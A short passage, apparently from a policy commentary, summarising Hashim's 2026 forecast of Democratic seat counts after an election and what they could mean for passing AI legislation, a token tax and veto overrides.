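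The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 House members (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Congress can pass many tax changes with a simple majority, which might let Democrats approve something like Casar's token tax on their own. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so on Hashim's figures they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members.

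Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition. The law he expects would require safety tests and official approval for the most powerful models. He doesn't predict new taxes or payments to the public, which would cost AI companies and their investors much more.
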